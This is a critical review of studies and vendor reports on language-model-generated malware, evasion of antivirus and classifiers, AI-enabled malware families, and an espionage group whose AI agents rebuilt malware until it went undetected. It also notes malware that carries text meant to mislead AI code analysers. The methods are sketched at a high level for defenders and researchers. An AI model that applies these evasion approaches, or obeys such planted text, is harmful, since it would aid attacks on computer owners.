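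This work is several years old, but later studies have found the same decline. Haque and colleagues (2025) assembled *LAMDA*, a collection of more than a million Android apps dating from 2013 to 2025, and showed that standard classifiers lost accuracy over the years. The Windows classifier that Saul and colleagues tested also declined, but its test files date from 2019 and 2020, so the result provides no evidence about recent malware.

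Classifier decay and the old frozen-product tests measure much the same thing, which is how well a detector performs when it is no longer updated but attackers keep changing their malware. Vendors avoid most of the decay by retraining on newly labelled files, so the faster the decay, the more files they have to label. Changes in legitimate software also cause decay, so not all of it is due to evasion. If language models let attackers redesign malware more often, classifiers should decay faster, and researchers could check this by repeating the same test on files from successive months.

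### Language models as malware analysts

Language models can do some of that labelling. An analyst usually has no source code for an unknown program and must work out what it does from its machine instructions, which can take hours. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that give part of this work to a language model. One system summarises an Android app function by function, then combines the summaries into descriptions of larger parts of the program. Others read records of what a program did when it ran.

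Such a summary can help an analyst even if the model's verdict is unreliable. Saul and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro raised too many false alarms to be used alone but worked well as one part of Trident, so a model may be more useful as one of several checks than as the only one.

Changing how code looks can also make language models misjudge it. In *Digital Camouflage*, Böke and Torka (2025) asked three general-purpose models to judge 40 short functions before and after disguising them, and the models often did much worse on the disguised versions. The functions were labelled as vulnerable or secure rather than malicious or benign, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about malware. Attackers also try to mislead language models that analyse their code.

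In August 2025 Microsoft described tests of Project Ire, an AI system that investigates a program using a human analyst's tools and writes up its evidence. In an earlier test on Windows drivers, a type of low-level software, it classified about 90 per cent of files correctly and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Microsoft then gave it nearly 4,000 files that other automated systems could not classify and that were waiting for human experts. It caught 26 per cent of the malware among them and flagged about 4 per cent of the harmless files. Of the files it flagged, 89 per cent were malicious.

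Those three figures imply that slightly more than half of the difficult files were malicious. In an ordinary feed, where malware is rarer, a larger share of the system's alarms would be false. Current models are well ahead of those available to Microsoft in 2025, so a newer system might catch considerably more. But at the rates Microsoft measured, human experts would still have had to find nearly three-quarters of the malware in that queue.

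## Laboratory experiments with malicious code written by language models

Project Ire and similar systems use language models to analyse malware. Other researchers have had models write it, to measure how much the code varies, whether it works and how often scanners miss it. Few experiments measure all three, and any one result can be misleading without the others. For example, a program that no scanner flags may also fail to run.

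### How much working programs can differ

In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea and Tapiador (2026) measured how much code varies when a model writes the same malicious program repeatedly. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 programs in Lua, a small scripting language. Each program finds files of certain types, encrypts them and sends them to another computer, as data-stealing malware does. For the first 100, they specified only what the program had to do. For the other 100, they also asked the model to make each version unlike the earlier ones.

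Every program in the sample worked, because the model tried again whenever one failed an automated test. The test ran each program on decoy files, collected and decrypted the data it sent, and compared the result byte for byte with the originals. Each working program cost an average of $0.41 in model fees in the first group and $0.73 in the second, excluding anything else an attack requires.

To compare the structure of two programs, the researchers converted each into a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of the code fit together. They calculated the distance between the trees by finding the fewest node additions, deletions and replacements that would turn one into the other, then dividing that number by the number of nodes in the larger tree. For example, the tree for "a + b" has three nodes (the plus sign, a and b), and the tree for "a + b + c" has five. Adding two nodes turns the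 first into the second, so the distance is 2/5, or 0.4. Identical trees have a distance of 0, and the maximum is 1.

To compare meaning, they used an embedding model, a neural network that converts a piece of code into a long list of numbers. Code that does similar things tends to get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the distance between two lists is one minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The lists are only a learned estimate of what the code does. Cohen proved that no method can always determine whether two programs do the same thing.

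The table gives the average distance between programs in each group, for each of the four parts that made up a program.

| Part of the program | Structure, first group | Structure, asked to vary | Meaning, first group | Meaning, asked to vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Encrypting them | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sending them | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
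| Connecting the parts | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The programs' structure varied a good deal even when nobody asked for variety. In the first group, 60 programs searched folders with a routine that calls itself for each subfolder, while 40 kept a list of folders still to visit. The two algorithms have different syntax trees but find the same files. Asking for variety most changed the code that connects the parts, which had been nearly identical throughout the first group.

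Analysts cluster new files into families so that they don't have to study each one from scratch. Hortea and Tapiador used an algorithm that groups programs with several close neighbours and leaves the rest ungrouped. When it compared the structure of programs in the second group, it left 88 to 93 per cent of them ungrouped for three of the four parts. An analyst relying on this method would have had to treat most of them as unrelated.

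When the algorithm compared the variants by meaning instead, it found a single group for three of the four parts. The researchers regard this as a possible problem for defenders, because the embedding model can't distinguish the variants. But a defender who wants to recognise a family would like its members to look alike. The single group would be a problem if it also included harmless programs that read, encrypt and send files, such as backup tools. The experiment did not test any harmless programs, so it does not show whether this would happen.

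### One signature for a hundred programs

Hortea and Tapiador also looked for short stretches of code that appeared in every program. They split the code into tokens, which are its individual names, numbers and symbols, and listed every sequence of one to ten tokens. They discarded sequences containing only Lua's own keywords, operators and standard names, because harmless programs would contain those too.

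A single remaining sequence, from either the code that sends the files or the code that connects the parts, was enough to match all 100 programs in each group. The file-finding and encryption code varied more, but two or three sequences were still enough to match every program. Signatures could therefore easily catch the same programs that clustering by structure had failed on. Spinellis had argued that scanning depends on how much code stays constant, and a few constant tokens can be enough however much the rest changes.

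In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers called signature-based detection "unviable" against such code and reported much larger structural distances, of 0.76 to 0.85 for the early parts of the program. The costs per program are the same in both versions, so the distances probably fell because the researchers changed the calculation rather than generated new programs. A structural distance is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated, and even a large one does not show that a scanner would fail.

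The evidence for the signature is also limited. The constant code came from the researchers' specification, which fixed how the four parts had to connect, so programs from another source may have less in common. The researchers found the signature by comparing all 100 programs, but a defender may have only one or two and have to guess which parts will recur. The researchers also did not test the signature on harmless Lua programs, so its false positive rate is unknown.

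The researchers deliberately excluded detection by behaviour from the experiment, so they did not use a sandbox or endpoint product to judge whether the programs were malicious.

### Different text, similar behaviour

Pianese and colleagues examined behaviour in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*. PowerShell is a scripting language that attackers often use because it is built into Windows and so is already on the victim's machine. The researchers collected 817 real malicious scripts and 1,127 one-line attack commands, and wrote a step-by-step description of what each one does.

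They used most of this material to fine-tune four open models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output, and were small enough to run on a good home computer. Each model then tried to reproduce 236 unseen scripts and commands from their descriptions. About half were one-line commands.

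The researchers ran each generated script and its real counterpart on identical virtual Windows machines with the security features switched off. They then applied 198 public detection rules to the logs. Each rule describes a suspicious action or sequence of actions, so the rules that a script triggers give a rough profile of its behaviour.

The researchers compared two profiles using the Jaccard index, which is the number of rules that both scripts triggered divided by the number that at least one of them triggered. If the real script triggers rules 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the generated one triggers rules 1, 2, 3 and 5, they share three of the five rules, so the index is 60 per cent. An index of 100 per cent means that both scripts triggered exactly the same rules.

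In the 212 cases where the real script triggered at least one rule, the best of the four models had a median index of 84.5 per cent, and 48.4 per cent of its scripts matched the real malware completely. The other three models matched it completely in 31 to 47 per cent of these cases.

The median gives very little information about the half of the scripts that scored lower. Because 48.4 per cent of the scripts scored 100 per cent, the median lies just below the complete matches, and a few more complete matches would have raised it to 100 per cent. Some of the lower-scoring scripts did not run at all. Depending on the model, 7 to 21 per cent of the generated scripts contained errors that prevented PowerShell from reading them. Even a complete match does not prove that a script succeeded, because an action can trigger a rule and then fail.

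Even so, the result is useful to defenders. A signature taken from the text of the original script might well miss the generated one, but in nearly half the cases both scripts triggered exactly the same behaviour rules. A defender with good rules for known behaviour would not need a new rule each time a model rewrote the code.

The models' task was to reproduce known malware, though, not to avoid the rules. An attacker who knew the rules might get a different result. Pianese and colleagues also say they didn't test whether the scripts could evade a working EDR product.

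### Scans of rewritten malware

In *LLMalMorph* (2025), Akil and colleagues measured how detection of existing malware changed after a language model rewrote parts of it. They had Codestral, an open model with 22 billion parameters, rewrite some of the functions in the source code of ten Windows programs, including ransomware and password stealers. This produced 618 variants. They scanned each variant three times on VirusTotal and three times on Hybrid Analysis, another online scanning service, and averaged the share of engines that flagged it.

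Between 59 and 83 per cent of VirusTotal's engines flagged the original programs. For the simplest program, with 230 lines of code, the average detection rate fell from 72 to 41 per cent after rewriting. It fell by 10 to 15 percentage points for four of the others and by less than two points for at least three. Of the 618 variants, 449 had a lower detection rate than the original, but that count includes variants that only one or two engines had stopped flagging.

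This average may fall even when the products people use detect nearly as much malware as before. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that most of ten leading antivirus products did well against malware altered by other automated tools, while some other engines on VirusTotal missed it fairly consistently. If ten weak engines out of 70 stopped flagging a file, its detection rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, even if the leading products' results did not change.

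Akil and colleagues also compared their variants of four programs with those from an existing tool that modifies finished programs without a language model. The average VirusTotal detection rates for the two methods differed by at most about six points. This gives little sign that using a language model made much difference to detection, though the comparison is small because the other tool produced only one variant of each program.

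They also tested three machine-learning classifiers, set to flag at most one harmless file in a thousand. Two of them missed all ten original programs, even though the programs were well known. The third flagged four of the originals and missed between 0 and 91 per cent of those four programs' variants, depending on the program and the kind of change. The 91 per cent figure comes from one classifier and one program.

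### Scans of newly written malware

In *MalGEN*, Saha and Shukla (2025) had models write new programs instead of changing old ones. They wrote 120 descriptions of what an attacker might want and gave each to eight open models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, once for Windows and once for Linux, for a total of 1,920 attempts. In each attempt, one stage of the system planned the program, another wrote its parts in Python, and later stages combined them and packaged the result as a standalone file.

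The system produced an executable file in 977 of its attempts, or 51 per cent. A single model that tried to do everything at once did so in 30 per cent. The failures had ordinary causes, such as faulty syntax, missing libraries and parts that did not fit together. Models have since improved so much that these rates are a poor guide to what a current one could do.

Saha and Shukla submitted the 977 files to VirusTotal, where more than 75 engines scanned them. No engine flagged about 447 of the files, or 46 per cent. This share varied little among the eight models that wrote the code, from 43 to 48 per cent. Usually only a few engines flagged each of the remaining files.

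The researchers also ran the files in a sandbox and tested whether seven standard classifiers could recognise them by their behaviour. The classifiers had been trained on public records of harmless programs and ordinary malware. They caught 63 to 76 per cent of the generated files, compared with 84 to 93 per cent of the malware among other programs from the same public collections.

The false positive rate in this second test is unclear. Saha and Shukla report that 67 to 80 per cent of the classifiers' alarms were correct, which implies that the test included harmless programs. But they describe it as a test on the generated files and do not explain which harmless programs it included or how many, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how often the classifiers would raise false alarms on a real computer.

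### Did the samples work, and were they harmful?

A scanner's failure to detect a file matters less if the file doesn't work. Akil and colleagues tested whether variants still worked by recording the requests that each program made to Windows while it ran in a sandbox. A variant passed if at least 96 per cent of the original's requests appeared in the same order, with any number of extra requests in between. If the original made requests A, B, C and D, and a variant made A, X, B and D, three of the original four would appear in order, so the variant would score 75 per cent and fail.

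The researchers applied this test to the variants that had lower detection rates than the originals. On the VirusTotal results, the share that passed ranged from 20 per cent for one ransomware program to 86 per cent for another, and for five of the ten programs it was under half. Many of the variants that did better against scanners may therefore have lost part of what made the original malicious. (The test can also be too strict, because a variant might achieve the same result through different requests.)

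One of the researchers, who had experience with malware, also spent 13.7 hours fixing errors so that the variants would compile, an average of about 80 seconds each. This work only got them to compile, so making them all function properly would have taken longer.

Saha and Shukla had no original programs to compare the files with. They relied on automatic tools that label what a program does when it runs, and every file showed at least three categories of behaviour from a standard list of attackers' tactics. They therefore argue that the files VirusTotal missed were not benign.

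Many of the actions these labels describe are also common in harmless software. The most frequent ability, found in 67 per cent of the files, was "scanning", which includes searching the computer for information, as inventory software also does. About a third of the files received the more worrying label for ransomware. The test machines had no network connection, so a program meant to send stolen data to a server could not have done so.

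Some of the engines that did not flag these files may have been right. The 46 per cent can't be converted into a rate of missed malware without knowing how many of the 447 files could have harmed anyone. Scanning harmless Python programs packaged in the same way would have helped to show whether the packaging set off some of the alarms about the generated files.

Hortea and Tapiador's check was stricter than either of these, since their programs had to deliver the right files in full. But Hortea and Tapiador supplied the target folder and the receiving program, and did not try to get the code onto a victim's computer or give it access to protected files. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* compared its generated scripts with real malware by the rules they triggered, not the damage they did.

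### Models small enough to travel with the malware

In these experiments, the model writes the code before any attack begins. Malware that generates code at run time could avoid sending requests to a model provider, which might expose it, by carrying its own model, if a small enough model could write the code.

*From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters on two tasks, each in Python and Lua. The first was to list the files in a folder and its subfolders, and the second was to create a backdoor, which lets an attacker send commands to the computer remotely. The researchers checked each program's syntax, then ran it to see whether it performed the task.

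No model with fewer than 300 million parameters managed either the file-listing task or the backdoor. When the three largest models received a plain description of the file-listing task, 14 to 25 per cent of their Python attempts worked. On the backdoor, the best model succeeded in 5 per cent of its Python attempts, and none succeeded in Lua.

The largest model did far better when the description gave the algorithm step by step. With the instructions that worked best, it almost always produced at least one working program in five attempts, for both tasks and in both languages. The next largest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, generally did worse with the longer description.

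When the description sets out the algorithm, the person who writes it does much of the work that the model would otherwise do. An attacker who knows every step could write the code themselves and put it in the malware. The model might still make the code look different on each machine, but the study does not measure how much the programs varied or whether any detector would have missed them.

Hortea and colleagues conclude that models of this size are not yet reliable enough to replace malicious code written by hand and need too much computing power for widespread use in malware. They ran the models on a server with a 32-gigabyte graphics card. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model would take up about 3 gigabytes, which is a lot for malware to carry unnoticed.

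Hortea and colleagues did not test compression, which would make the model smaller, or fine-tuning, which might improve small models. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, compression reduced the best model's complete matches from 48.4 to 35.9 per cent, although two of the other models lost almost nothing. Hortea and colleagues suggest that defenders could look for the heavy memory and processor use that running a model causes, but this idea still needs testing.

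### Which disagreements are real

The five studies used different checks and different detectors, which explains many of the apparent conflicts between them.

| Study | Check that the code worked | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hortea and Tapiador | Complete test on decoy files | Clustering and signatures built for the study |
| Pianese and colleagues | Comparison with real malware in a sandbox | Public behaviour rules |
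| Akil and colleagues | Comparison of requests to Windows | Online scanning services and three classifiers |
| Saha and Shukla | Automatic labels for behaviour in a sandbox | VirusTotal and seven behaviour classifiers |
| Hortea and colleagues | Tests of each task in a sandbox | None |

None of the researchers tested the code on a computer running an up-to-date security product, so their figures can't be compared with the protection rates in certification tests.

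Two of the studies nearly agree about how well a small model performs. Hortea and Tapiador also tried the 1.5-billion-parameter model on their file-finding task in Lua, and only 5 per cent of its attempts worked. Hortea and colleagues report a success rate of 6 per cent for the same model's single attempts at a similar task in Lua. The higher rate they report, 30 per cent even with a plain description, is the chance that at least one of five attempts works.

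The small model's results also show that a measure of variety can mislead. Few of its programs passed the tests, but those that did had larger average distances between them than Claude's programs, in both structure and meaning. Hortea and Tapiador read the code and found stray text and calls to functions that do not exist. The programs differed because they were faulty, and this variety would not help an attacker.

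The difference between the two sets of VirusTotal results is real, but the headline figures make it look larger than it is. Saha and Shukla emphasise the share of files that no engine flagged, while Akil and colleagues report the share of engines that flagged each file. If one engine out of 75 flags a file, the first figure excludes that file, even though the other 74 engines missed it. On the second measure, an average of 4 to 7 per cent of engines flagged Saha and Shukla's files, while more than half flagged most of Akil and colleagues' programs.

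The likely reason is that antivirus companies already knew the ten programs Akil and colleagues used, and the model rewrote only some of their functions. Saha and Shukla's programs were new, so there was no earlier version for a signature to match. New malware written by a person has the same advantage. To find out whether a language model adds anything, researchers would have to give people and models the same tasks and scan the results in the same way, which none of these studies did.

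The studies' results on behaviour also seem to conflict. The scripts in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* behaved much like real malware, while Saha and Shukla's classifiers were clearly worse at recognising generated programs than ordinary malware. But the models had been given different tasks. The PowerShell models were copying particular scripts, while those in Saha and Shukla's study were combining actions in new ways. Classifiers also lose accuracy on newer malware written by people, so some of the drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with language models.

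The results on signatures are compatible too. Existing signatures missed many of Saha and Shukla's new programs, which nobody had seen before, but Hortea and Tapiador could write one new signature that caught a hundred variants, as a defender could after catching some copies. An attacker could then change the code that the signature matches, but none of the experiments ran long enough to show how quickly attackers and defenders could respond to each other.

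## AI-enabled malware found in use

The laboratory experiments were too short to show how quickly attackers and defenders respond to each other, but records of real attacks could. Security vendors have records of files and alerts on their customers' machines, but they rarely know how an attacker wrote a file. Model providers can see what attackers ask their models to do, but rarely whether the resulting file worked on a victim. Google has some of both kinds of record, because it runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins.

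### PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malware families with new AI features, three used in operations and two experimental. The program designed to rewrite itself was not in use, and as far as Google's descriptions show, none of the three in use rewrote itself. Google's summary could easily lead readers to think self-rewriting malware was already being used in attacks, because it describes malware that writes scripts and disguises its own code while running.

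PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, prompts Gemini for new code to help it avoid antivirus software. One version requests a rewrite of the whole program every hour. If this worked, the program would be metamorphic malware that uses a language model to rewrite itself. But the developer had disabled the function that replaces the old code, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a device or network. Google reports no test of rewritten copies, so it is not known whether they would have run or evaded scanners.

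A finished PROMPTFLUX would also have had weaknesses that older viruses did not. Every new copy had to keep the Gemini access key and the instructions for the next rewrite, which would give a scanner something constant to look for. PROMPTFLUX also depended on a Google account, which Google disabled, whereas the Apparition virus of the late 1990s needed only a compiler on the victim's machine to produce a new version of itself.

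In June 2025 Google saw APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The malware poses as an image generator while it queries an open language model, hosted by the company Hugging Face, for Windows commands that collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. It runs the commands it receives without checking them and sends the results to the attackers. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

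APT28 could have done most of the model's work here in advance. The requests are fixed, so the malware has the same job on every machine and only the wording of the commands can vary. APT28 mainly gains by keeping the commands out of the file, where a scanner could find them. Google does not report how many computers PROMPTSTEAL infected or how often security products stopped it. Later samples were better disguised, so its developers evidently thought it worth improving.

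The other two families in use show how broad the category is. FRUITSHELL contains text meant to mislead AI systems that analyse code. QUIETVAULT steals software developers' access tokens, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets.

### PromptLock and other programs without victims

The fifth family on Google's list was PromptLock, which Google labelled a proof of concept. In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. As it runs, it uses a language model to write scripts that search, copy and encrypt files. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, not on a victim's computer, and said it looked like a proof of concept. Researchers at New York University then recognised it as their own prototype, which they had uploaded to VirusTotal while testing it.

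ESET was right about what PromptLock's code could do. But the only people known to have run it at that point were researchers who wanted to see it work, so it had not acted against the interests of any computer's owner. Files on VirusTotal seldom come with information about who has run them or why.

The same doubt applies to the more recent CLOSEDQUORUM, the Windows program that polls four commercial models on what to do next. Fetterman's *The Closed Quorum* (2026) describes it as having "fully autonomous command and control", but Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) points out that nobody has confirmed its use in an attack.

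### Google's reports in 2026

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described HONESTCUE, malware that uses Gemini to generate the source code for its second stage. This second stage is a short program that downloads and runs other malware. The samples differed only slightly from one another, and a single user had submitted them to VirusTotal. Google concluded that one person or a small group was probably still testing the idea, and it had not yet seen government-backed groups gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. The sellers of a service called Xanthorox advertised it as a custom AI for writing malware, but Google found that it ran on commercial models, including Gemini.

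Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report describes the "industrial-scale application of generative models" by attackers, but the malware in it is less dramatic than that phrase suggests. Attackers linked to Russia used two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain filler that a model probably wrote to hide the malicious code. LONGSTREAM, a downloader, checks the daylight-saving status 32 times. Google does not describe either program as rewriting itself on the victim's machine.

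PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that ESET discovered, uses a model while running. It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and the reply specifies where to tap or swipe. Google found no apps containing it on its Play store and does not say how many phones were infected.

The May report also says that HONESTCUE queries Gemini for ways to disguise itself. In February, Google contrasted HONESTCUE with PROMPTFLUX on this point, and the May wording closely matches the earlier description of PROMPTFLUX. The May claim is probably a mix-up, but anyone who reads only that report will count two self-disguising programs instead of one.

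| Family | What the model does | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's code | None. Experimental and unfinished |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands while the malware runs | APT28 used it against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches the victim's machine for secrets | Google saw it in operations |
| PromptLock | Writes scripts while the program runs | None. A university prototype |
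| HONESTCUE | Writes the second stage | None reported. Probably a test |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Wrote filler code in advance | Attackers used both against Ukrainian organisations |
| PROMPTSPY | Chooses where to tap and swipe | No count of infected phones |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Chooses from a fixed list of actions | None confirmed |

Google's later reports are mostly about AI agents that carry out attacks, not adaptive malware. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* covers the September report, which describes attackers using agents to break into a cloud service, then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

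In November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' system compares the code of widely used software before and after a security fix. The system then works out which flaw the fix closed, writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and launches it against computers that have not yet installed the fix.

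*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google found such systems "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though it expects them to become stealthier. That finding may partly reflect which attackers get caught. Google learned of this operation from a server the attackers had left exposed, and it is less likely to learn of quieter operations.

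Much of the code AI writes for these attacks fails, as it did in the laboratory. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

### Unit 42's 405 samples

Google's reports describe individual cases. Unit 42 tried to measure how much AI-linked malware reaches real targets. It searched its records for 405 samples and found 12 on machines running its parent company's endpoint product. Between 15 and 20 appeared in separate records of files that firewalls and endpoint software had sent for sandbox analysis. Unit 42 concluded that about 97 per cent of the samples had never reached a production environment, and that its products had blocked every attempted delivery to a customer.

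Most of the rest were demonstrations, files that companies had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it. Some of the demonstration ransomware directed payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw money. PromptLock was therefore one of many demonstrations, and Unit 42 is right that VirusTotal counts exaggerate the number of attacks.

The 97 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it appears because Unit 42 searched only for exact hashes. If an attacker sends each victim a different file, the copy on VirusTotal and the copy on a customer's machine will have different hashes, so the search won't match them. By 2017, most malware files already appeared on only one computer, so a search for 405 ordinary malware files might also find very few on customers' machines. Unit 42 did not run that comparison, so it is unclear whether 3 per cent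 is low compared with ordinary malware.

The endpoint records run from December 2024 to June 2025, but Unit 42 does not say when the 405 files first appeared. Any file that first appeared after June 2025 could not have matched a record but would still count among the 97 per cent.

Of the 12 files that did match, Unit 42 lists eight as variants of FunkSec, a ransomware family that researchers believe a model partly wrote, though its text mentions only seven. The other four were the fake recipe finder, a fake Dropbox installer, a password stealer and a file disguised as part of a Chinese security product. Unit 42 included the last only because attackers had distributed it alongside AI-themed bait. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running or changing after detection. The study therefore covers fairly conventional malware with some connection to AI and offers little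 evidence about adaptive code.

The study could have revealed some failures by Unit 42's own products, because Unit 42 compared records of the files present on machines with records of alerts. A file that was present but triggered no alert would have been a miss, and there were none. But somebody had already identified all 405 files, so the study could not have revealed malware that nobody had noticed, however many customers it had infected.

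Twelve files are also too few to establish a low miss rate. By the calculation used earlier for small tests, a product that misses 22 per cent of such files would still have a 5 per cent chance of catching all 12. Eight of the files belong to one family, so they are not fully independent. If each of the five families counts once, a product with a miss rate of 45 per cent would have the same chance of catching all five. Palo Alto Networks sells the products that blocked the files, and outsiders cannot check its records.

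### The group that rebuilt its malware

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a very different case, in which an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used its Claude models. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. The group mainly targeted government, military and diplomatic organisations in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, along with makers of military drones.

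The group used AI agents to automate the rebuilding of its malware. The agents monitored whether security products detected the group's tools. When a product detected one, the agents changed and rebuilt it, and they were meant to repeat this until it went undetected. The group then used the new version in its operations. The people involved mainly adjusted the agents' instructions when needed.

GTG-20006's malware is the clearest public example of adaptive malicious code in real use. Malware developers had long tested their code against antivirus engines and changed it by hand, but GTG-20006 used AI agents for both tasks. PROMPTFLUX was meant to change on the victim's computer, whereas GTG-20006's agents changed the malware on the attackers' side, so it did not have to contain or contact a model.

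How well this worked is unclear because Anthropic does not report how many rebuilds a tool needed, how long each took, how often the agents gave up or broke the tool, or how long a new version stayed undetected. A tool that passed the group's own check could still have triggered an alert on a victim's machine.

The number of victims is also unclear. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted in "operational planning, reconnaissance, and live operations", so some may only have been planned targets. Anthropic confirms that the group stole data from several organisations, including the mailboxes of at least two drone component manufacturers, but does not say how many of these thefts depended on rebuilt malware. Some relied on stolen login details or on tricking people into approving a sign-in, and neither method needs a malicious file on the victim's computer.

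Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. This is a sensible way to warn other companies, but the cases can't be used to estimate how common automated rebuilding is. Anthropic also has no comparison group, such as a similar espionage team working without AI. It has a commercial interest in showing that it catches misuse, although reporting that its own model helped Russian spies is bad publicity.

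### Whether the two findings conflict

Unit 42 found that existing defences caught everything it studied, while Anthropic found a group whose malware changed until defences no longer caught it. The two companies studied different things at different times, so their findings don't contradict each other.

| | Unit 42 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 405 known files with some link to AI | Operations that used Claude, including GTG-20006 |
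| Period | Endpoint records from December 2024 to June 2025 | December 2025 to August 2026 |
| Selection | As broad as possible | The most notable and novel cases |
| Main evidence | Files and alerts on customers' machines | Attackers' use of the model |
| Not reported | Malware that nobody had identified | How often rebuilt malware evaded products on victims' machines |

Unit 42's endpoint records end five months before Anthropic's cases begin, and models improved considerably in between. Even if the periods had matched, Unit 42 would probably not have found a group like GTG-20006. If one malicious file in a hundred came from such groups, a random selection of 12 files would include none from them 89 per cent of the time. Unit 42's selection was also not random, since it drew on public collections and files that its own systems had analysed, where malware that spies build for a few dozen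 targets is likely to be scarce.

Unit 42 and Anthropic disagree in their general conclusions. Unit 42 writes that the AI component "does not evade detection", as if this were true of all AI-enabled malware. Anthropic writes that AI has shifted costs onto defenders, "at least in theory". Neither company's evidence can support such a broad claim.

The narrower claims from Anthropic and Unit 42 are compatible, because Anthropic's warning is mainly about static detection, while Unit 42 credits sandboxes and behavioural analysis with many of its detections. Defenders would most want to know whether behavioural detection caught GTG-20006's rebuilt tools, but Anthropic does not report this.

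Security vendors could find part of the answer. Anthropic shared technical details of these operations with industry partners, and a vendor could search its stored records for the group's tools, then publish how many ran without an alert and for how long. The count would miss versions that nobody has identified, but the study would still test vendors' products against malware that someone had rebuilt to avoid them.

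### How analysts infer that AI wrote the code

Analysts can only count AI-written malware if they can recognise it. The best evidence comes from a model provider's records, which may show an attacker asking for code that later turns up in an attack. Google and Anthropic have such records only for their own models, and there are none when an attacker runs an open model on a private computer.

An access key or a prompt in a file shows that the malware uses a model, or was meant to, but not who wrote the malware. Development tools sometimes leave more useful evidence of who wrote it. COINBAIT, a set of fake web pages for stealing cryptocurrency users' login details, contained a component from Lovable, a service that builds websites from written descriptions, and loaded its images from Lovable's servers. This is good evidence that the attackers used Lovable, but it doesn't show how much they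 wrote themselves.

Analysts otherwise rely mostly on style to judge whether a model wrote the code. COINBAIT's code was full of wordy log messages, each with the same prefix, which Google took as another sign that a model wrote it. CANFAIL contained comments marking certain blocks of code as unused. These comments are stronger evidence of a model than neat formatting, because a person hiding malicious code in filler would have little reason to label the filler.

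In May 2026 Google reported an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a system administration tool. The script contained textbook-style explanatory comments and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google concluded with "high confidence" from the script's structure and content that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The invented score is decent evidence that a model wrote some of the text in the file, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the script.

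Fast development is even weaker evidence of AI use, because a programmer working without AI can easily compile a program several times a day. Unit 42 nevertheless took seven FunkSec builds in six days as a sign of AI assistance.

All these signs are unreliable. Models learned to program from code that people wrote, and some people write tidy comments and cheerful log messages. People also copy code that a model wrote for somebody else. Anyone can delete the comments in a minute, so analysts will mostly identify careless users of AI. None of the companies gives an error rate for its judgements.

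AI authorship is a poor sign of malice because models now write much ordinary software. AI-written malware may also make attackers harder to identify. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discusses a report by the security company Bitdefender on a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its collection of malware, with seven families of remote-access tools. Analysts often link attacks to one group because the attacks use the same tools, and Uren expects this to become much harder if groups can produce new tools so easily.

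### How much malware is AI-assisted?

It is very hard to see how anyone could have measured the share of malware that is AI-assisted, but the research literature now includes a claim that it rose from 2 per cent in 2021 to half in 2025.

"AI-assisted" could mean that a model wrote the whole program or that it fixed one bug. A finished file would show no sign of a single bug fix, so normally only the malware's author would know about it. The term's meaning must also have changed over the period. ChatGPT was not released until November 2022, so few malware authors in 2021 could have had the kind of help that the 2025 figure presumably counts.

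"Half of all malware" is just as vague, because it could refer to files, families, attacks or infections. In the feed from November 2015, two old families accounted for 41 per cent of the Windows programs. If a model had helped write just those two families, 41 per cent of the files would have been AI-assisted, but only two of more than a thousand families.

Errors in recognising AI-written code would distort the count further. Suppose that a style test correctly flags 80 per cent of AI-written malware and wrongly flags 10 per cent of malware written by people. In a collection of 1,000 malware files, of which 100 are AI-written, it flags 80 of those and 90 of the other 900. An analyst who counts the flags will report that 17 per cent of the files are AI-written instead of 10, and people will have written more than half of the flagged files. If the collection contained no AI-written files,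 the test would still flag 10 per cent of it.

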